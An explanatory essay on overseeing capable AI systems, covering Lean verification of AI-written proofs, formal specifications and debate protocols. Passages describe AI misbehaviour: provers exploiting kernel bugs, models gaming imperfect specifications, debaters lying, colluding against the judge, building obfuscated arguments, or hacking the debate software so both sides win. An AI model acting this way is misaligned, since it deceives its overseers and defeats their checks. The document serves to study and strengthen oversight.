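The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but someone still has to confirm that this is the intended statement. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a mistake at this stage causes no visible failure, because the theorem in the file is true, even though it isn't the intended one.

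Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an author formalises it like this:

*For every even number n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.*

This statement has a one-line proof, although it looks about right. Let p and q both be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition "if p and q are both prime" is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true. The same choice works for every n. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem does not establish that n is a sum of two primes. The author should have written "p and q are both prime *and* p + q = n".

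A single word can matter as much in real research. Removing "closed" from the invariant subspace problem reverses the answer. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point x gives a list of points, and the finite combinations of these points form a subspace that the operator maps into itself. A standard theorem shows that such a list is too short to generate an entire infinite-dimensional Hilbert space this way, so the subspace is neither zero nor the whole space, as the problem requires. Replacing "Hilbert space" with the more general "Banach space" would be just as bad, because the theorem would then be true but already known, since Enflo and Charles Read constructed counterexamples in Banach spaces in the 1980s.

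Go Check Yourself tested for both mistakes. The auditors expanded every definition in Anthropic's statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the word "closed" and found that the proof then failed, as it should. Tests like these can expose a bad formalisation, but devising them takes knowledge of the subject.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but weaker than the published one. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is roughly the claim that no algorithm can always solve 3-SAT in much less than exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that a list of simple conditions all hold. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm is 2 raised to some power, multiplied by a comparatively small factor. In the paper that power grows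 like n log log n / √(log n), but in the Lean version log log n is squared, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. Both powers grow more slowly than n, so either version refutes ETH, but Lean has not checked the paper's faster running time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the two versions by hand and judged the Lean statement correct for the weaker bound.

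Not every formal statement gets this attention. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after OpenAI's October release, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The prover also tends to write the formal statement. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that one model found the ten proofs the company released in August 2026 and then translated each into Lean. Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), says that other copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof for its refutation of ETH reviewed that proof, and that AI models compared it with the printed version. Copies of a model are likely to misread a definition in the same way.

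Machine-checked proofs still help the overseer a great deal, because it has to understand only a statement and the definitions behind it, which may fill a page or two, instead of millions of lines of proof. Almost anyone could do this for Goldbach's conjecture. The Unique Games Conjecture requires someone who knows the field, but many more people understand it than could prove it.

### Axioms, kernels and hardware

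An author can make anything provable in Lean by adding a suitable axiom, or by writing "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including these placeholders, so the overseer should always ask for the list. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians merge objects they want to treat as the same, such as 1/2 and 2/4. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any nonempty collection.

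Together with Lean's built-in rules, these axioms are stronger than ZFC. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding, for each whole number n, an axiom stating that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them satisfy every axiom of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist.

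An overseer who doubts the axioms can still use many of the results. Mathematicians have shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ claim, which says that no number has a certain computable property. To accept a Lean proof of such a claim, the overseer only needs to trust that Lean's theory is consistent. The invariant subspace result is about infinite objects and is not a Π₁ claim, so accepting it takes more trust in the axioms.

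The kernel might also contain a bug that lets someone prove 0 = 1, and therefore anything else. This is the one place where the prover's ability matters, because a model that developers reward for every accepted proof, and that makes millions of attempts, is much more likely to stumble on such a bug than a mathematician trying to prove a theorem. The usual defence is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people. Go Check Yourself used three, one each in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The auditors also tested whether the Rust kernel would reject the proof if they disallowed the axiom of choice, and it did. Agreement between kernels does not rule out an error in the theory they all implement.

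Finally, the computer has to work properly. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong, after a calculation about prime numbers gave inconsistent results. Repeating a check on different machines makes an error like this very unlikely to matter. The kernel and the hardware are the same for every proof, so each new proof adds to the evidence that they work, but someone has to examine the meaning of each new statement separately.

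### Certainty and understanding

Many mathematicians think that all this misses the point of a proof, which is understanding. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving famous problems was only ever a proxy for understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating it as a benchmark. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, thinks AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it, so for 2027 it has started requiring every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that a formal proof of an earlier result of Alpöge's was making people confident of the statement, but that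 the effort to digest the argument had "just begun".

Human understanding, however, has been a less reliable check than mathematicians would like. Mathematicians relied on the classification of finite simple groups even though its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages and no one person had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reports that when the company Axiom Math formalised the classification in November 2026, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages as Helfgott repaired it, and doubts about it ended only with a formal version in November 2026.

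Understanding can also come later, and may come sooner when people know the result is true. A simpler refutation of ETH appeared a month after the first two, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Within days of Anthropic's counterexample, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote an explanation of it for human readers.

An overseer who only has to accept or reject a conclusion needs only certainty, which the medallists' objection doesn't dispute. But an overseer usually wants to use the conclusion, so it also matters what the theorem implies. Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT saves any work. Even the better of its two versions tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. OpenAI's paper doesn't give this number. Someone who had seen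 only the verified theorem might have concluded that hard scheduling problems would soon become easy.

### Proofs about software

The same method can apply to what AI models make. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel proposes "scalable formal oversight", a form of the proof-carrying code mentioned in the previous section. A model that writes a program must also prove that the program meets a specification, a formal description of what the program should and should not do. A related technique puts a monitor between the model and the outside world to block any action that breaks a formal rule about what the model may access.

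A specification is easy to get wrong, even for a simple task. Suppose the overseer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The overseer might add that the output must contain every number in the input and no others. A program that drops repeated numbers can still pass. The specification is right only once it also requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

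People can agree on whether a specification correctly defines sorting. The same is true of some important safety properties, such as that a program never reads another program's memory. Security is harder to specify. A proof that encryption software always computes the correct result does not rule out an attacker working out the key from how long each calculation takes, unless the specification covers timing. A specification can exclude only the kinds of attack its author thought of.

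Von Hippel accepts that the approach covers only what one can prove or disprove, so it would not, for example, stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. It also costs more than having no safety system, and it does nothing about programs that work exactly as specified but harm society.

No one has a precise definition of goals such as "harmless" or "good for the patient". A developer could choose a formula that approximates the goal, and a model could then prove that its output satisfies the formula. But the kernel cannot check whether the formula matches the goal, and a capable model working to satisfy the formula may well find cases where the two differ. Asking the model to write a better specification does not help by itself, because the overseer still has to judge whether that specification describes what people want.

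## Can a debate between two models show what the judge cannot check?

A proof checker cannot confirm that a contract is fair. A person has to judge each passage, and a long contract has more passages than one person can read carefully. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested that a second model could direct the person to the passages that matter:

1. Two models receive the same question.
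2. Each model states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

Suppose two models are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the model defending Alaska points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The model defending Bali replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. The debate ends when neither model expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

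The full case for either destination would cover prices, weather, beaches and much else, with replies to each point. The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument and reply. A model loses if it abandons its answer halfway, for example by suggesting Hawaii instead.

### Narrowing a claim to one point

Suppose one model, the defender, gives seven as the number of primes up to 16. The other model, the doubter, has the correct count, which is six. In each round, the defender splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and the doubter picks a half whose count is wrong.

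| Disputed range | Defender's count | Defender's counts for the two halves | The doubter disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the previous claim, and then that 15 is 3 × 5 and so not prime. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so the defender cannot get rid of the error. If the total were right, the defender could give correct counts throughout, and the doubter would have nothing to dispute. A hundred rounds are enough for all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

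Debate therefore works even for fragile claims, such as the earlier example that an odd number of 1,000 human answers are "yes". In each round, the defender says whether the number of yeses in each half is odd or even, and the doubter picks a half to split next. After ten rounds, the judge asks a person one question. With a single prover, the judge would have to ask nearly all 1,000 questions.

The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The model disputing the proof has to name the first mistake, such as a lemma on page 1729. The two models then argue about that lemma until they disagree over a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. Because the disputing model has to name the first mistake, it cannot keep moving its objection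 to earlier steps. Irving and colleagues accept that readers may feel uneasy about this, and consider it an open question whether people can judge such inferences reliably.

### Why a fast judge can settle very hard questions

In the mathematical version, the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that H can solve directly. If a model supplies a solution x, the judge can also settle claims of the form "there is an x that H accepts", which are the problems in NP. With an opponent, the judge can settle claims such as "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts x and y". The defender picks x, and the doubter looks for a y that makes H reject.

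If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory. The proof is short:

1. By a standard theorem, one can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …", ending with a condition that H can check.
2. The defender chooses a value at each "there is", and the doubter at each "for every".
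3. If the statement is true, the defender has a good choice at every turn, whatever the doubter does. If it is false, the doubter does.
4. The model with the right answer can therefore force a win, and H only has to check the final condition.

Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by checking every possible debate one at a time, reusing the same memory.

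The proof does not depend on how H works internally. If H includes a step where a person gives a judgment, the models choose their statements in the same way, so the theorem still holds (it relativises). The person answers only ordinary questions, whereas Shamir's protocol would need the person's judgments at points that do not correspond to any text.

However, the outcome of a debate is good evidence only if the models play well. An amateur who watches two experts play Go can count the score at the end, and the result is good evidence of who was winning at the start. The same score between two beginners would be very weak evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems take the form of a two-player game. Irving and colleagues describe their theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

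### A debate about consistency

A debate can also test a claim about every whole number, such as the claim that for every x there is a prime y larger than x. The doubter names an x, say 10, the defender answers with 11, and the judge checks that 11 is prime and larger than 10. If the claim were instead that every x has a whole number y with y² = x, the doubter could win by naming 2, which is not the square of a whole number. The judge sees only one x, so to accept the claim for all whole numbers, it must assume that the doubter chose the x the defender was least likely to be able to answer.

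Now suppose that the judge accepts only Peano arithmetic, and the defender claims that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The claim means that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, so the doubter moves first:

1. The doubter has to produce a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
2. The judge checks the proof line by line.
3. If a line is wrong, or the doubter has no proof to offer, the defender wins.

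If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every attempt will fail at step 2. The judge will then correctly rule that the theory is consistent, although by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory's own axioms do not prove this. The defender does not have to offer any argument. It could cite the proof of consistency in ZFC, but the judge does not accept ZFC's axioms.

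The judge's verdict that Peano arithmetic is consistent does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the verdict is not a proof. It relies on the premise that if there were a proof of 0 = 1, the doubter would have found it. Once the doubter has failed, that premise is logically equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic. If the premise is true, no such proof exists, because the doubter would have found it. Conversely, if no such proof exists, the premise is true however incompetent the doubter is.

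The debate has therefore replaced an assumption about numbers with an equivalent one about a model. This can still help, because the judge can test the model. For example, the judge could give the doubter theories with known contradictions, such as Frege's, and see how often it finds them. But success in these tests is evidence only about contradictions short enough to find. If the shortest proof of 0 = 1 were too long for any computer to store, even an excellent doubter would lose, and the judge would accept a false claim. A century of mathematics without a contradiction provides the same kind of evidence, though a strong model might search much more thoroughly.

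### Winning strategies that no program can follow

Logicians studied such games long before anyone proposed them for AI. Around 1960, Paul Lorenzen explained logical validity through dialogues between a proponent and an opponent, and Leon Henkin treated "for every" and "there is" as moves in a game. Jaakko Hintikka later developed a similar idea into an account of truth. In Hintikka's game, the defender chooses which part of an "or" sentence to defend, the doubter chooses which part of an "and" sentence to attack, and the players swap roles when they reach a "not". A sentence is true exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins however the doubter plays.

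A winning strategy can exist even though no program can follow it. Consider this claim:

*For every program x there is a number y such that, for every number z, if x halts after exactly z steps, then z is at most y.*

The claim is true. If x halts, y can be the number of steps it takes, and if x never halts, any y will do. But no program can compute a suitable y for every x, because one could then solve the halting problem by running x for y steps and concluding that it never halts if it hasn't halted by then.

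A doubter that knows the defender's code can even win every time. It writes a program that runs the defender on the program's own text, waits for the defender's y, runs for more than y further steps and then stops. The doubter then names the number of steps this program takes. The defender loses even though its claim is true, and a judge who trusts the result would reject the claim.

This problem does not arise in the debates that can decide every problem in PSPACE, because their statements have limited length. A program could in principle find the best move by searching through all possible statements, but the search could take exponential time.

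### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorem is of little use for real models if an honest model can win only by an exponentially long search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that avoid such a search. In the simplest one, the honest model does only slightly more work than the task itself requires, proportional to T log T for a task of T steps, even if the dishonest model has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

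Take a contract with 1,000 passages, and a defender that claims every passage is correct:

1. The defender writes out the whole check, including the verdict it expects a person to give on each passage.
2. The doubter names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge looks only at those entries and checks that step. If it is a verdict on a passage, a person reads that passage.

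If the contract has a bad passage, a defender that claims it has none must have written at least one false step, and the doubter can find that step by doing the check itself. The person has to read only one passage, whereas the single-prover protocol with majority votes needed about 4,000 human answers.

Unlike soundness against a single prover, the guarantee requires one of the two models to follow the honest strategy, though it then holds whatever the other model does. People judge debates only during training. In use, developers accept the defender's answer unless the doubter points out a flaw, so the only evidence for a particular answer may be that the doubter raised no objection.

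The example also assumes that everyone would give the same verdict on a passage, although people often disagree. Irving and colleagues noticed a related problem in simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest model could choose a plausible outcome at every step and still arrive at an extremely unlikely result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the two models produce random numbers together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. The result is random if either model chose randomly, so a dishonest model cannot control it.

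In one example, a researcher asks a model to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the doubter disputes this estimate, the judge asks real people. The defender wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters, and the doubter wins otherwise.

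The protocol for uncertain judgments is efficient only if small changes in people's answers have little effect on the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments the protocol requires grows with K².

The contract does badly by this measure. Suppose people always approve each of its 1,000 passages, and then the chance of approval falls to 99.9%. The chance that all 1,000 are approved drops from 100% to about 37%, so K must be more than 600 and K² more than 360,000. Reading the whole contract would take less work. Defining each verdict as the majority vote of several people would lower K if most people agree about each passage. This would take little human time, since the models predict all the votes and the judge collects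 real ones only for the disputed step.

A constant number of human judgments can still be very large, even when K is small. With K at 1, the paper's constants require about 20 million human judgments to settle one dispute. A more careful analysis could probably reduce that number a great deal, and a Lean version of the proof uses different constants.

The main drawback of these protocols is that the defender has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. A model may propose its own plan, but it must then justify the plan in the same detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when a powerful model reaches a conclusion by a method that cannot be written out this way. Both models also have to predict human judgments very accurately, and the protocols do not account for questions that people consistently get wrong.

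### How little the judge has to read

A judge who has to check only one step must still find it in a very long record. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) calculates how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. For a question n bits long, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. These problems are exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with one short set of notes allowed for each length of question.

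The method applies debate to the judge's own work. Suppose the judge's procedure for deciding a debate consists of m simple logical operations. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the doubter gives the position of one that is wrong. Reading this position takes about log₂ m bits. The judge then reads three more bits, which are the operation's two inputs and its claimed result, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. For a procedure with a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits in all.

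No method can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge that reads k bits has fewer than 2ᵏ places it could ever look. If every bit of a million-bit question could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach any of them, which takes at least 20 reads. Letting the judge choose at random where to look lowers that minimum by at most about three reads.

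The paper puts the number of bits the judge reads at around 20 for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is too low for some problems, because the number depends on the length of the judge's procedure. If the procedure has a trillion operations, the judge reads 43 bits, which is still very few. But a human judgment about a passage involves much more than reading a bit, and the paper leaves open how to count such judgments. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

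### Cross-examination and market making

A dishonest debater can exploit vague language. Suppose the defender claims that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". If the doubter disputes the first count, the defender lists 2, 3 and 5. If the doubter disputes the second, the defender lists 5 and 7. Each list looks acceptable, but the defender has counted 5 twice.

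Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020. The doubter may question separate copies of the defender that cannot see one another's answers. If it asks one copy whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5 and another whether "between 5 and 10" does, the copies either contradict each other or commit to a meaning under which one of the counts is wrong. A simpler commitment helped in an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. The honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, compared with 74.4% when it did not.

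In theory, cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP, including some whose solutions are exponentially long. No judge could read such a solution, but the copies of the debater being questioned must all give answers consistent with a single solution.

Market making is a related proposal in which one model predicts what a person will conclude after hearing all the arguments. A second model earns a reward for finding arguments that change this prediction. Once it can't find any more, the developers use the prediction as the answer. They must trust that the second model has not missed an argument that would have changed the person's mind, and that the person's conclusion would be true.

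| Method | Problems it can reach with the best possible play |
|---|---|
| The judge works alone | P, solvable in polynomial time |
| One model gives a solution for the judge to check | NP, with solutions that are quick to check |
| Debate | PSPACE, solvable with a feasible amount of memory |
| Market making | At least EXP, solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP, with solutions that one can check in exponential time |
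| Market making with references to texts of any length | Every problem that some program can decide |

The judge has the same ability in every row. The methods lower in the table can handle harder questions because the models do more work that nobody else can repeat.

### Can the judge rely on the debaters?

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, at least one of which is truthful. A much stronger defender might tell lies that the doubter cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would have the same network play both sides, which makes the models equal. If speaking first is an advantage, the models can make their statements at the same time, or debate twice and swap places. Equality is unnecessary when the defender has to write out the whole argument, because the honest side can then win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.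 But equality alone does not make a doubter good enough, since two copies of a model may be equally unable to find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

The debate protocol does not require either model to lie, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty wins more often, so that training makes both models honest, but they describe one way this could fail. Once both models are honest, they lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins. Developers can train each model against older versions of its opponent, but the problem could still return.

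Two copies of one model might also cooperate against the judge. The main defence is that one side's gain is the other's loss, so a model that helps its opponent deceive the judge gives up its own reward. Rewarding both models for honesty would be worse, because nobody can define honesty well enough to measure it, and the models could agree on a consistent set of lies. The defence works only as long as the rules are enforced. Irving and colleagues mention that a model could break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. The other model could report the attempt to win that debate, but it would then give up the chance to win every debate.

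The most serious objection is that lying may be easier than refuting a lie. The central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal is that lying is harder, though they say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. It fails in the earlier hash example if the defender computes the hash of a short input beginning with 111 and then denies that any short input beginning with 111 produces that hash. The defender needs only one calculation to prepare this lie, but the doubter would have to reverse the hash function to refute it.

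One possible remedy is to let each model see the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. The doubter might then find the input among them. Irving and colleagues expect this access to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute. It would not help if the string came from someone else and neither model knew the input, in which case the honest answer would be that neither can tell.

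Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward the answer "nobody can know", but only if the model can defend it. For example, a model might say that a certain game cannot be decided within 100 moves, and support this by holding out for 100 moves against an opponent that is trying to win. "Nobody can know" will win every debate if the judge accepts it too easily, but if the judge is too strict, models will claim more than they know, and the opposing model may be unable to show that they are guessing. A defender is hardest to expose when it gives a long, plausible argument and does not itself know which step is wrong, because its activations then contain no hidden answer for the opposing model to find.

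## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

A judge who cannot follow a whole argument relies on the doubter to name the false step. A dishonest defender can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that neither debater can find.

### How the problem arose in human debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions, for example about icebergs or a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online and kept those who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Debaters had to split each claim into smaller ones and then debate one of these. Earlier rule changes were meant to prevent vague language, evasive answers and endless repetition. But for every physics question they studied, it still seemed possible to build a long argument for the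 wrong answer in which an honest opponent could not find the mistake.

They explain the method with an example from logic. Suppose the defender wants to support a false claim F. It picks some statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false, claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false. The doubter knows that one is false but cannot tell which.

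The defender can then split each claim again. To support a claim X, it picks a new uncertain statement B and asserts "if B is true, then X is true" and "if the first statement is true, then X is true". If X is true, both statements are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. If the original claim is false, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

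The physics debaters did something similar in ordinary language. They chose subclaims that sounded like something an honest debater would say, and that would probably be true if their answer was right but had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong.

### Why it does not help to know that a flaw exists

Barnes and Christiano also give an example, slightly simplified here, about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too large for anyone to factor. A fast test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose the defender claims that it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The doubter can run the test, so it knows that one of the claims about the ranges is false. But it can't always tell which, because if it could, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand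 times.

In the earlier debate about the number of primes up to 16, the doubter won because it could count the primes in each half. Here it can only guess, so the debate will almost certainly end with a number that does not divide RSA-2048. The judge checks that number and finds that the defender was right about it.

The judge can't simply believe a doubter who insists there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest doubter can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the debaters disagree about how likely a long argument is to contain a mistake, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

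Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than finding factors. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. One honest argument had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete, and many of those claims could each have undermined the whole argument if wrong. On the smallest claims, the widest gap between the two sides' probabilities was 100% versus 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

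The honest debater could try to start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. But it may have reasons that are hard to explain to a judge, such as a feeling, from working on many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so their experiments do not show how well obfuscated arguments would work against a stronger opponent.

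The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes that the debaters always find the best move. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited ability, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have enough computing power to verify in full. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by requiring the defender to write out the whole argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

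Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the opponent never has to find the flaw. The prover argues for an answer, and the opponent, called the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes", and the prover receives a small reward that is larger on average the more probability the estimator gave to its answer.
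2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
4. The protocol compares the estimator's probability for the claim with the one implied by its new figures for the subclaims. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted in step 2, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
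5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim. The possible gains and losses increase by a fixed factor each round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with this verdict.

Whatever the prover gains from the comparisons, the estimator loses.

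Suppose the prover supports a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero. It gives each subclaim 99% and adds that exactly one of them is false, so its figures are consistent. If the next round is the last and the prover picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying that 99% is too high also averages zero, so a prover that cannot find the flaw gains nothing on average.

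A prover able to identify the false subclaim could pick it, challenge the 99% estimate as too high, and gain 0.99. The estimator therefore needs all the knowledge the prover has. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving says the two should be similar models and the estimator should have access to the prover's reasoning. Irving expects a much stronger prover to find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

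### Stability

An honest prover can have trouble with this protocol too. Suppose all 100 subclaims and the conclusion are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same figures as before. Its probability for the conclusion is now wrong by 100 percentage points, but its probability for each subclaim is wrong by only one point, so the prover can gain very little by disputing any one subclaim.

To win, the honest prover needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims cannot produce a large error about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the estimator's probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε whenever its probability for every subclaim is off by at most some small ε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims is only 100-stable.

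With this definition, the guarantees for a debate of d rounds are:

- **Completeness:** If the prover is honest, can answer every subclaim and makes only ρ-stable arguments, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** For every prover there is an estimator, needing not too much more computing power, that limits the prover's average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

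Completeness holds because an estimator that starts with a wrong probability must eventually either change its position or contradict the person in the last round. By then the stakes have grown enough to offset the prover's earlier losses. Under the soundness bound, a prover that lies on a tenth of questions can expect at most about 90% of the honest reward, even if its arguments are unstable. Instability can therefore make the judge reject true answers, but it does not let a prover earn more reward by lying.

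The first version, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability. The original definition required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the errors in the subclaims. In an example from Brown-Cohen and Irving, anyone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the conclusion with 95%. The original definition limited errors in the estimator's *conditional* probabilities, its probabilities for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected definition limits only errors in its *marginal* probabilities, its overall probabilities for each subclaim.

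The change matters because an estimator can assign probabilities under which subclaims fail together. Suppose 99 studies all support a claim that depends on a majority of them, and the estimator gives each study a 90% chance of being right. If their errors were independent, the majority would almost certainly be right. But the estimator could assign a 19.8% chance that 50 of the studies, chosen at random, are all wrong. Each study would still have a 90% chance of being right, but the majority would have only about an 80% chance. Under the corrected definition, errors can grow in each round even when the evidence is unanimous, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as they grow.

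### What training would have to achieve

The guaranteed reward can be very small. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, it is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in a single round. The error η has to be much smaller than that, or the prover could lie without a noticeable loss of reward. The bound on the estimator's computing power grows with 1/η². It also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, because the estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations.

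Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but developers can't use their method to construct it because every step uses the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) similarly object that debate theory in general shows that winning strategies exist but not that models can learn them. They construct cases where competing debaters never learn to answer correctly but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a few wrong verdicts by the judge can cause several times as many wrong answers.

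The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An overseer cannot tell from the result of one debate whether the answer is true. To accept that answer, the overseer has to trust that training worked and that the question resembles the ones used in training.

### A protocol with a guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that avoids several of these problems. In its example, a model does a social science research project and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge agrees to accept the claim if most published papers in the field are correct and support it.

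Suppose the model labels two thirds of the papers as supporting the assumption. If the assumption is actually unjustified, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly labeled as support, since otherwise a majority would still support it. A sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so checking one of the supposedly supporting papers at random finds a false label at least one time in four.

Now suppose the model says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single wrong paper would remove the majority, and a random check finds it only one time in 50. To be certain, the doubter would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the doubter win immediately by showing that an argument is this fragile. The full protocol works like this:

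1. The prover answers the question.
2. It splits the claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into the prover's answer to the claim, or the prover loses.
3. The doubter calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, the prover loses.
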